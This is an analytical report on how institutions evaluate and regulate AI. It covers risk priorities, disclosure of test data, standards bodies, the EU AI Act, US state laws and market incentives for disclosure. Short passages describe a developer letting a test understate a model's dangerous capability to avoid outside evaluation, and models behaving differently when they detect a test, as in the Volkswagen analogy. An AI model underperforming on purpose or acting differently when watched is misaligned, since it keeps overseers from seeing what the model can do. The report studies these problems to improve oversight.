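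Institutions agree least on thresholds. The signatories of the Paris Declaration left safety standards to national authorities, which may set different limits. Chemical and biological risks are a partial exception, because developers' thresholds for them appear more alike than their thresholds for most other dangers.

Experts can differ on how much evidence a finding needs. The guidelines on randomised trials set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. To meet it, a result must be strong enough that a product with no effect would produce one at least as strong in fewer than one in 200 trials. Many researchers use 0.05, or one in 20. A trial of hiring software with a p-value of 0.02 would count as evidence of an effect at the 0.05 threshold but not at 0.005.

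The sixth premise is strongest for automated tests of what models can do, where ten governments and many individual experts now accept similar procedures. Agreement on values is wider, but it does not make one institution's results usable by others. Institutions agree on some metrics and on hardly any thresholds. Regulators in Canada and Japan could already ask a vendor for much the same documentation of an automated test, but each would still have to choose its own measure of fairness and the largest gap it would accept.

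## Why institutions disagree about what to measure and disclose

Institutions have made more progress on how to run an automated test than on which tests matter or how much to publish. Another year of meetings may settle some of these disagreements, but others will last longer because institutions worry about different harms, answer to different governments and have very different budgets.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

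Nobody can test for everything, and experts disagree about where to start. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. They used the Delphi method, as the project on evaluation practice did, and ran three rounds in late 2025.

Each expert picked the three risks that worried them most. If they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Almost three quarters of the experts therefore left the most popular choice out of their top three.

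An institution's priorities also depend on how it adds up harm. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming that current practices continue, they gave dangerous AI capabilities and false information almost the same average severity (3.49 and 3.44). But they put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. An institution that wants to reduce average harm has reason to treat the two about equally, while one that wants to prevent the worst outcomes would test for dangerous capabilities first.

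The probability estimates are not very reliable. Experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give such outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The study provides much stronger evidence that priorities differ than that any one ranking is right.

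Better testing could settle only some of these differences. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk are largely about facts, while disagreements about who should deal with it are largely about values. For example, a test can show whether hiring software treats older applicants worse, but not whether the vendor, the employer or the firm that supplied the language model should fix it.

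These differences become a practical dispute when money and legislation are involved. Kalkar and colleagues argue that American lawmakers are designing independent verification around catastrophic risks from a few frontier developers rather than more common harms. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Hiring software that wrongly rejects 1,000 women a year would fall far below that threshold. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher than the bill's, so even people who agree to concentrate on "catastrophic" risks may mean quite different events.

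Institutions have good reason to start with frontier models. Some mistakes would be irreversible, and Saeri and colleagues think that, for the most severe harms, businesses using a model would act too late or on too small a scale. Employment regulators can already investigate a biased hiring tool, whereas few institutions can test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But evaluators who look only at the underlying model learn little about how an employer uses it, and money spent on expertise in testing models is not available for expertise in how they are used.

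Kalkar and colleagues suggest that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent verification and evaluators only apply them. The criteria would include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people a system affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether they can contest its decisions. Hiring software could qualify on the last three even though it is unlikely to cause deaths. People would still disagree about priorities, but they would debate them in a legislature instead of leaving the choice to whoever commissions the tests.

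### When an institute's mandate changes

An institution's priorities can also change with its government. The American institute that tests advanced AI has had three names since 2023.

| Name | In use from | How officials described its work |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Identify, measure and mitigate the risks of advanced AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Support the adoption and secure deployment of American AI, and track competition with China |
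| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research |

The first description comes from *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. The second comes from slides by NIST (2026), the centre's parent organisation, and the third from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre took its latest name after an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

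The centre's work changed less than these descriptions suggest. It began a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, under its first name. Their first benchmark, a test of chemistry risks called DualChem, came out in October 2026, when the centre was using its third name, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre has also reached testing agreements with more developers, although CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that officials renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. The original institute had emphasised public safety and national security, so fairness in hiring was never among its main priorities.

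Control of the US AI safety centre and its openness have changed more. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politicians will alter or mute the centre's findings to please industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money.

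The name changes probably did not stop publication. Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August 2026, more than a year after the first renaming and before the second. The centre still publicly discusses how to run tests, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft practices for evaluating uplift, a word that institutions have used in several incompatible ways. But outsiders see less of what the centre's own tests find.

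The international network changed its name too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* set out the founders' aim of aligning "AI safety research, testing, and guidance". In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The members had run joint tests before the change, and they wrote shared guidance after it. NIST, the American centre's parent, announced that guidance in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Officials with quite different priorities apparently still agreed that evaluators should report uncertainty.

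A law could make an institute's mandate more stable. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding. If it passes, a future president would find it harder to redirect the centre, but Congress could also write a narrow mandate that would be hard to change.

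### What disclosure costs

Evaluators who publish everything make their work easy to repeat, but they may also help people misuse a model or train one to pass the test. In its guidance, Canada's ISED presumes openness and says evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. ISED also identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold.

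| Material | Danger of publishing it | What evaluators can share instead |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons | Readers could use the answers | How the evaluators built and checked the dataset, possibly with invented examples |
| Successful ways around a model's safeguards | Attackers could copy them | A general description for the public, and the details for the developer or a trusted institute |
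| Test questions | Developers could train on them | Some of the questions, with the rest held back |

Holding back questions also gives evaluators a way to detect contamination. Suppose they randomly divide 1,000 questions, publish 200 and keep 800 secret. A model later scores 90% on the public questions and 75% on the secret ones. The margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 800) ≈ 0.051

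or about five percentage points. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 15, and the evaluators should trust the lower score. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions, since developers can use published ones to generate similar material for training.

DualChem shows a drawback of this secrecy. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale also found that models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. FedScoop quotes a Scale executive saying that the questions had to be ones no model had seen. Keeping them secret protects the test, but chemists outside the project can't check whether the official answers are right or whether the questions are as dangerous as Scale believes. Scale also sells evaluation services, which gives outsiders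 a reason to want such a check.

Like Kalkar and colleagues, ISED would give different readers different amounts of detail. Other government institutes would be among the trusted readers who could see sensitive material. If a second institute in the network repeated the DualChem test, the public would have more reason to trust the result without seeing the questions.

But someone has to decide who counts as trusted. A government institute is an obvious choice, but a university laboratory that has criticised the developer might be a better checker and still be denied access. Developers can also call almost any embarrassing detail a trade secret, which is another reason for the binding arbitration that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

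Some secrecy is harder to defend on ISED's grounds. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Parts of it may describe sensitive tests, but a framework's purpose and general method would rarely help an attacker, and other countries can't adopt a procedure they have not seen.

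### Whether frontier models need their own standard

NIST wants to draft a single standard for testing AI across different sectors. In its outline, it acknowledged that large models are harder to test than other systems. Evaluators cannot easily split such a model into parts and test each one, and they usually cannot prove mathematically how it will behave, so they estimate probabilities. A single standard would still have advantages. A hospital might buy one product that reads X-rays and another, built on a language model, that summarises patients' notes, and it would want reports on both to use the same terms.

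In comments sent to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers of frontier models, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted these models with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That software can make mistakes, but it only takes in X-rays and only produces diagnoses, so evaluators know in advance what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developer may not know which of its abilities are dangerous. Evaluators therefore must start by imagining how someone could use it to cause harm.

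The Forum also wanted the standard to explain marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Suppose 5% of novices can plan a dangerous experiment unaided, 30% can do it with an internet search, and 33% can do it with a search and the model. The last figure is 28 points higher than the unaided rate but only three points higher than the rate with a search alone. The three-point difference is more useful for deciding whether to release this particular model.

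This measure has a weakness if existing AI models count among the other tools, as the Forum's wording allows. If five models are released in turn and each raises the success rate by three percentage points over the previous one, every release looks minor, but the total increase is 15 points. Evaluators can avoid this by also publishing a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without any AI.

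Frontier developers would benefit from separate guidance based on their own practices, and the Forum recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's own reports. This interest is a reason to have others review the guidance, but it does not refute the argument about X-rays. The Forum also made a modest request for an appendix that would extend existing international standards rather than replace them.

A shared core with an appendix seems workable, as long as a company can't use the appendix to avoid the core. The Forum makes this easier by distinguishing models from systems and accepting that evaluators can assess some risks only in the finished product. The developer of a language model could then follow the appendix, while the hiring company that builds on the model would follow the general rules for its own software. The boundary would need regular revision because models that count as "advanced"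 now may be ordinary within a year.

### Who can afford to take part

Every extra requirement costs a small evaluator more, relative to its income, than a large one. Suppose evaluators need a secure office to handle confidential models, at a cost of £200,000 a year. A firm that does 50 evaluations a year must add £4,000 to the price of each, while a firm that does four must add £50,000. The smaller firm may be the only one that knows about a subject such as disability discrimination in hiring. Abdu and Jacobs point out that large companies have sometimes supported complicated standards because the standards keep competitors out.

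Governments also differ in their capacity to evaluate AI. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Only 11 jurisdictions had set up such institutes when *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* was published, and Kenya is the only African member of the international network. Countries without an institute had no part in deciding what the network's guidance should cover, though they can read it.

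Language adds another fixed cost. A country translating a 600-question test into nine languages would need 5,400 translated questions. If a specialist took 15 minutes to translate and check each one, the job would take 1,350 hours, or more than eight months of full-time work. The cost is about the same for a language with one million speakers as for one with 100 million, so tests tend not to be translated into smaller languages. Translation alone may not be enough. ISED gives the example of a question asking who is prime minister of Canada, which tests knowledge of one country and has an answer that changes.

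The hiring company therefore can't use a two-point gap between women and men on applications in English to judge how the software handles applications in Swahili. The software may misread a Kenyan qualification and reject capable women and men equally often. The gap would then stay small even though the product served Kenyan applicants badly.

The cheapest remedy is for every evaluator to state which languages the test covered, so that readers can at least see which are missing. Countries can also share the work of building tests, as South Korea and Singapore did when they jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. Several companies pledged at a 2026 summit in India to improve multilingual evaluation, but the pledge will help Kenyan applicants only if someone pays for the tests. A common fund, like the clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists proposed, could pay for the tests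 and for secure facilities that small evaluators share.

### Evaluations presented as standards

Abdu and Jacobs raise a more basic objection. They ask why anyone should accept an agreement on a set of evaluations as authoritative, even if institutions could reach one. Their argument has five steps.

1. **Standards get their authority from how people make them.** Experts in the subject agree on a technical procedure, usually through a recognised body. ISO, for example, has rules for voting, balancing the interests represented and dealing with opposing views. Most standards are voluntary, so they work only if the people they affect accept them.

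2. **AI evaluations have different origins.** Developers built them to find out whether a new model was better than the last one. They often release evaluations without consulting anyone, and many of them sell the models under test.

3. **Companies and officials nevertheless talk about evaluations as if they were standards.** Abdu and Jacobs quote OpenAI describing its work on child safety as creating "industry-wide standards". They also point to the American centre, which got the word "standards" in its name in 2025 while evaluations remained central to its work.

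4. **This reverses the usual order.** In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use an evaluation to check whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation often comes first and takes the standard's place.

5. **Evaluations therefore gain authority that nobody has earned for them.** Power moves from lawmakers, and from experts in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection, to AI companies. Political questions about whose safety matters start to look like technical ones.

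They conclude that policymakers should ensure that meaningful standards come before evaluations and that the public interest is considered in developing both. They do not think that making evaluations look more like standards would be enough to make them good tools of government, because people would then trust evaluations even more without noticing the political choices they contain.

The second step is well supported for many benchmarks, whose designers often gave no evidence that their tests were valid. The third step relies on selected quotations, which show that some influential people talk this way but not how common it is. One quotation fits poorly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that of testing aircraft and cars. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a reason for delaying regulation, which it may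 be, but Amodei was admitting that AI evaluations are not yet like established standards.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because people often need to measure something before they can agree on a standard for it. Nobody could sensibly have proposed a two-point limit on the shortlisting gap before someone measured a few products and found whether their gaps were nearer one point or 20. An early evaluation can inform the deliberation that Abdu and Jacobs want, as long as nobody treats it as the result of that deliberation. They accept that standards and evaluations have long developed together, which leaves room for measuring first.

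Abdu and Jacobs's comparison also presents standards-setting somewhat too favourably. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires only what it calls rough consensus. Since around the 1980s, small groups of companies have written standards among themselves to avoid slower and broader negotiations. Abdu and Jacobs describe both practices and acknowledge that industry has had too much influence over standards in general. Some recent work on evaluation has been more open than these practices, with public consultations on NIST's drafts and on the guidance from the evaluation-practice Delphi study.

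The best reply is that a claim can be true and checkable without political authority. If the hiring company says its gap is below two points, an auditor can confirm it even if the company invented the test alone. The objection applies once someone argues that the product is therefore fair, or that regulators need not look further. Then it matters who decided to compare women with men, who marked the applicants as qualified, and whether anyone consulted the applicants.

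This reply supports using evaluations as evidence, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered when officials use them to decide what people must accept. Consultation on how to run a test doesn't supply the authority for such decisions, because it usually begins after someone has chosen what to test. When a government relies on an evaluation, it should therefore disclose who chose what to measure and give the people affected a chance to challenge that choice.

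### Shared procedures and local thresholds

Institutions could compromise by agreeing on how to measure a property and letting each country decide how much of it to require. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* supports a similar approach, arguing that standardised evaluations could serve countries with different rules, including those where testing is voluntary. Companies would save money, and new competitors would find it easier to enter foreign markets. The compromise also partly answers Abdu and Jacobs, because officials accountable to voters would make at least one of the political decisions.

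Countries with different limits could share one test of the hiring software fairly well if evaluators published the measured rates rather than just a pass or fail. But the limits affect how large the test has to be. With 12,000 qualified applicants of each sex, the margin of error was about one percentage point, so a measured gap of 0.8 points could be as large as 1.8. That would satisfy a country with a two-point limit, but a country with a one-point limit could not tell whether the product passed. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take 25 times as many applicants, or 300,000 of each sex. The countries would have to agree in advance how precise the test should be and who would pay for the extra precision.

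A shared procedure also contains choices that some countries may reject. If the procedure relies on recruiters to decide who is qualified, a country that distrusts recruiters would need a different panel to mark the applications, and so a partly different test, because setting a stricter limit would not correct for the recruiters' judgments. If evaluators keep the parts of the procedure separate, another country can replace the panel or add a language without rebuilding the rest.

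The compromise of sharing a test but letting each country set its own threshold is much weaker for dangers that cross borders. Employers in Canada can obey a Canadian limit on the shortlisting gap whatever Japan decides. But if nine countries forbid the release of a model that could help people make biological weapons, and a tenth lets a developer publish its weights, people in all ten can download it. For such models, the most permissive country's threshold applies everywhere in practice, so governments would have to agree on the threshold as well as the test.

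## How evaluation norms become binding through standards, law and markets

The last of the seven premises is that companies have a reason to follow evaluation norms. Without one, the hiring company could keep a shortlisting gap of ten percentage points to itself, even if every government had agreed on how to measure it. The reason could be a law, customers who insist on evidence, or competition from vendors who can show better results. Formal standards can help in each case by giving legislators and buyers a fixed text to refer to.

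### How a norm becomes a formal standard

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their shared committee, SC 42, takes up a proposal, experts draft a text, and national standards bodies vote on it. A draft normally needs support from two thirds of the committee's participating members, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

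The best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. To certify a company, an auditor examines its records and interviews its staff. The hiring company could earn a certificate by showing that it decides what to measure, measures it, and makes someone responsible for acting on bad results. But the standard sets no limit on the gap, so an employer could not learn from the certificate whether the gap was one point or ten. In 2025, ISO and IEC added requirements for the certifying bodies, as ISO/IEC 42006. These should make certificates more consistent, but certification still covers only the management system.

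Committees have good reason to standardise management before individual tests, because a test may become saturated before they approve it, while a procedure for reviewing test results can remain useful through many generations of models.

NIST reached a similar conclusion when it planned a standard for testing AI. Its *Outline* (2025) proposes that the agency write a preliminary "zero draft" with help from the public and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 took up the proposal, NIST would have no more say over the final text than any other contributor. The draft would define terms and help organisations choose tests that suit their purposes. It would not prescribe particular tests, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly.

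It distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the product suits a particular use. In the hiring software example, an auditor who confirms the two-point gap has verified version 3.2, but a hospital that wants to screen nurses with the software still has to validate it. SC 42's own series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, was still under development in July 2026.

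### How European law relies on standards

The European Union usually writes general requirements into law and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If legislators wrote a test into a statute instead, they would have to amend the statute whenever the test went out of date. Harmonised standards become a route to compliance in four steps.

1. The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard for certain requirements of a law. For the AI Act it asked two, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023.
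2. Experts write a draft, and national members and other interested parties comment on it.
3. The Commission reviews the published standard. If it accurately reflects the law, European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

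The standard remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show that its own method is good enough, so most companies will probably prefer the standard.

The weakness of this arrangement is that late standards delay the law. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the delay was one reason the EU amended the Act this year and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Those rules will apply to most of these systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into already regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028.

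EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management system, was the only harmonised standard for the Act to have reached the Official Journal by October 2026. It changes rather little for the hiring company, because it deals with governance, documentation and control of the product over its lifetime, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything". The standard on managing bias, which bears most directly on the shortlisting gap, was still a draft. A vendor can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that it manages quality properly, but not yet to show that its product treats women and men alike.

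CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of AI standards. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip the final vote if its consultation goes well, and the drafters address any comments in the next version. Faster standards would help companies prepare, but the process was already hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This bears on Abdu and Jacobs's question of why anyone should accept a standard as authoritative.

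### What the EU requires of the most advanced models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard for such protocols exists, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one.

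Until there is one, developers can point to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Its safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), nevertheless asks for much of what researchers on evaluation recommend:

- internal validity, external validity and reproducibility
- elicitation at least as good as the people who might misuse the model could manage, with tools like those it will have in use
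- tests of whether safeguards withstand deliberate attack
- qualified staff with enough computing power and time, for which 20 business days is usually appropriate
- evaluation by independent outsiders as well as by the developer

Signatories still choose the tests and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is only one of the examples they consider when looking for other risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code also leaves open how much access outsiders should get.

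A developer can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second is when the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. Suppose the old model scored 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and the new one could score 70%, but reaches only 59% because its developer used a poor prompt. The low score would help the developer avoid an outside examination. The Code's rules on elicitation are meant to prevent this, but the developer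 is the first to judge whether it has met all of these requirements, and it benefits when a test understates what the model can do.

### What American measures compel

The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have acted. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the state measures, along with proposals in Congress, as of October 2026. Most of the measures involve independent evaluators, but they require very different things.

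| Measure | Status | What it compels |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state designates qualified IVOs, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
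| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot with up to five IVOs, which companies may use if they wish |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require very large frontier developers to have an assessment every six months |
| White House testing framework | Finalised in August 2026 | Nothing; companies take part voluntarily |

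Illinois goes furthest by requiring independent audits of large developers. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

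The Illinois statute requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). Developers write these frameworks themselves. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether a developer has a suitable framework and follows it, and need not test the model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as covering model risks and mitigations.

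California's SB 813 could matter even though nobody has to use it. Buyers and insurers who want an evaluation will be able to choose from a list of organisations that have shown the state their expertise, independence and methods. A later law could require developers to use these organisations.

The White House framework is the hardest to assess. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials announced on 3 August that they had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date. CBS News found it still unpublished in September. A company could follow an unpublished framework if officials showed it a copy, but its customers could not tell which tests it had passed.

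### Why good companies might disclose without a law

Economists have a well-known argument that competition alone can make companies reveal how good their products are. Suppose three firms sell hiring software of quality 9, 6 and 3. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay according to quality, and if a firm doesn't disclose its quality, they assume it is the average for all the firms that haven't disclosed.

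| Firms still silent | What buyers assume about them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6 and 3 | 6 | The firm with 9 |
| 6 and 3 | 4.5 | The firm with 6 |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody, since silence now reveals the truth |

If buyers cannot tell three firms apart, they value each at the average, say 6. The best firm then proves its quality and earns 9. The average for the other two falls to 4.5, so the middle firm proves its quality too. Buyers can then infer that the firm that has disclosed nothing is the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked for AI, governments would have little need to require disclosure.

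It stops working when disclosure is expensive. If proving its quality costs each firm the equivalent of 2 points, the best firm still gains, because 9 − 2 = 7 is more than the 6 it gets by staying silent. The middle firm would then be left with 6 − 2 = 4, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't disclose and can't be told apart from the worst firm. If the cost is 4 points, the best firm would be left with 5, so no firm wants to disclose first.

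The evaluation fee is only part of this cost. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that when a company documents its product's weaknesses, it gives a guide to those weaknesses to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it. A risk the company recorded but did not fix can do more damage in court than one it never acknowledged. A rival that publishes little avoids this danger.

Disclosure fails in a different way when buyers cannot compare the metrics. Suppose each firm picks its own test, and the two weaker firms find tests easy enough to give them a 9. Buyers now see three identical scores. If they know that firms do this, they will value every product at 6, as they did when no firm had disclosed anything. The best firm has paid for an accurate test and gained nothing. This is why the third premise, on common protocols, supports the seventh.

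Buyers also have to understand what they see. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey was small, but these practitioners judge companies for a living, and an ordinary employer is unlikely to assess AI risks any better.

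Far fewer of the AI developers contacted for the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed to submit a report in 2025 than in 2024. This does not look like unravelling, in which silent firms would come under growing pressure to disclose. The new questions may have put some companies off, but the pressure on silent firms was evidently too weak to make them take part.

### Common reports, procurement and certificates

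Asking every company the same questions can make disclosure easier. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 countries had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer questions on topics such as how they identify and evaluate risks, handle incidents and protect their models, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

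The OECD framework makes companies' statements about their practices easier to find, and readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question more easily than they can compare reports that each company designs for itself. But most answers are prose. For example, one company may write that it tests for bias before each release and another that it has a bias review board, with neither giving a number. The OECD also does not check whether the answers are true, and a company with poor results can fill in the framework as well as one with good results.

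Large buyers can do more, because they can refuse to buy from vendors that don't disclose test results. A government department might, for example, consider only hiring software that has been independently tested. In the earlier example, with a disclosure cost of 2, even the firm of quality 3 would then disclose, because a net gain of 1 is better than losing the sale.

This has happened in data security with SOC 2, a voluntary standard under which auditors examine how well a company protects its customers' data. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how large businesses began to demand SOC 2 reports from suppliers, until suppliers found them hard to do without although no law required them. The researchers expect certificates for trustworthy AI to spread in the same way. SOC 2 is an encouraging example of how fast a norm can spread, but a single AI certificate could not serve as many customers.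 Security controls, such as restricting who can log in to a database, are similar from one company to the next, whereas a system that shortlists fairly for office jobs may not decide fairly on loans.

To address this, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certifying products in use at several levels. The lowest level would rest on evidence that many companies already have, and higher levels would require increasingly strong evidence that the product benefits people. They compared ten existing instruments and judged that only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gave buyers a strong signal, while six gave none. They did the scoring themselves and were arguing for a new certificate, so the exact count matters less than the general pattern, which fits the limits of ISO/IEC 42001.

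Connecticut's verification pilot addresses the legal risk of disclosure by letting a company whose product passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Evaluation can then protect the company in court as well as expose it, but a company that expects to fail still has no reason to volunteer.

### Crash tests

Advocates of common AI evaluation often point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings of new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Manufacturers now advertise their safety ratings and design cars with the tests in mind.

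Car buyers get a star rating from a single organisation, Euro NCAP, so they do not have to compare three firms' results on three different tests. A carmaker cannot avoid a bad rating by staying silent, because Euro NCAP can buy a car and crash it. In 2017 it gave the Fiat Punto no stars.

An AI evaluator can buy access to a chatbot and some hiring software in much the same way, but not to a model that a developer uses only internally or a version without safeguards. A car's structure is also fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas a vendor can change its software the day after the test. And a crash test resembles the event people fear, because a wall stops a car in the same way whether or not engineers are watching. Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a better comparison for evaluation awareness, because the cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

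### Financial accounts

Accounting shows what it takes to make disclosure compulsory. After the crash of 1929, American law began to require companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts. Accountants gradually built up common rules for preparing and auditing accounts. An auditor's approval means the accounts fairly present the company's finances under those rules, so a company close to bankruptcy can still receive it.

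Compulsory audits did not prevent the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron in 2000. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

Illinois has borrowed from this tradition by requiring audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. In finance, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but for the safety of frontier models there are only recent proposals, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist and the four assurance levels. The first auditors in 2028 will therefore have to decide much of what the phrase means.

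Accountants also have an easier subject, because they can convert sales in different countries into one currency and add them up. AI evaluators have no common unit for adding a shortlisting gap to a rate of dangerous answers. Investors who lose money because of false accounts can sue, and sometimes they can sue the auditor. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations to become evaluators, but it would free them from one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful.

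### ESG ratings

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance show that a market in evaluation can produce conflicting results. Many investors wanted such ratings, and several agencies supplied them, each with its own method. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings and found an average correlation of only 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

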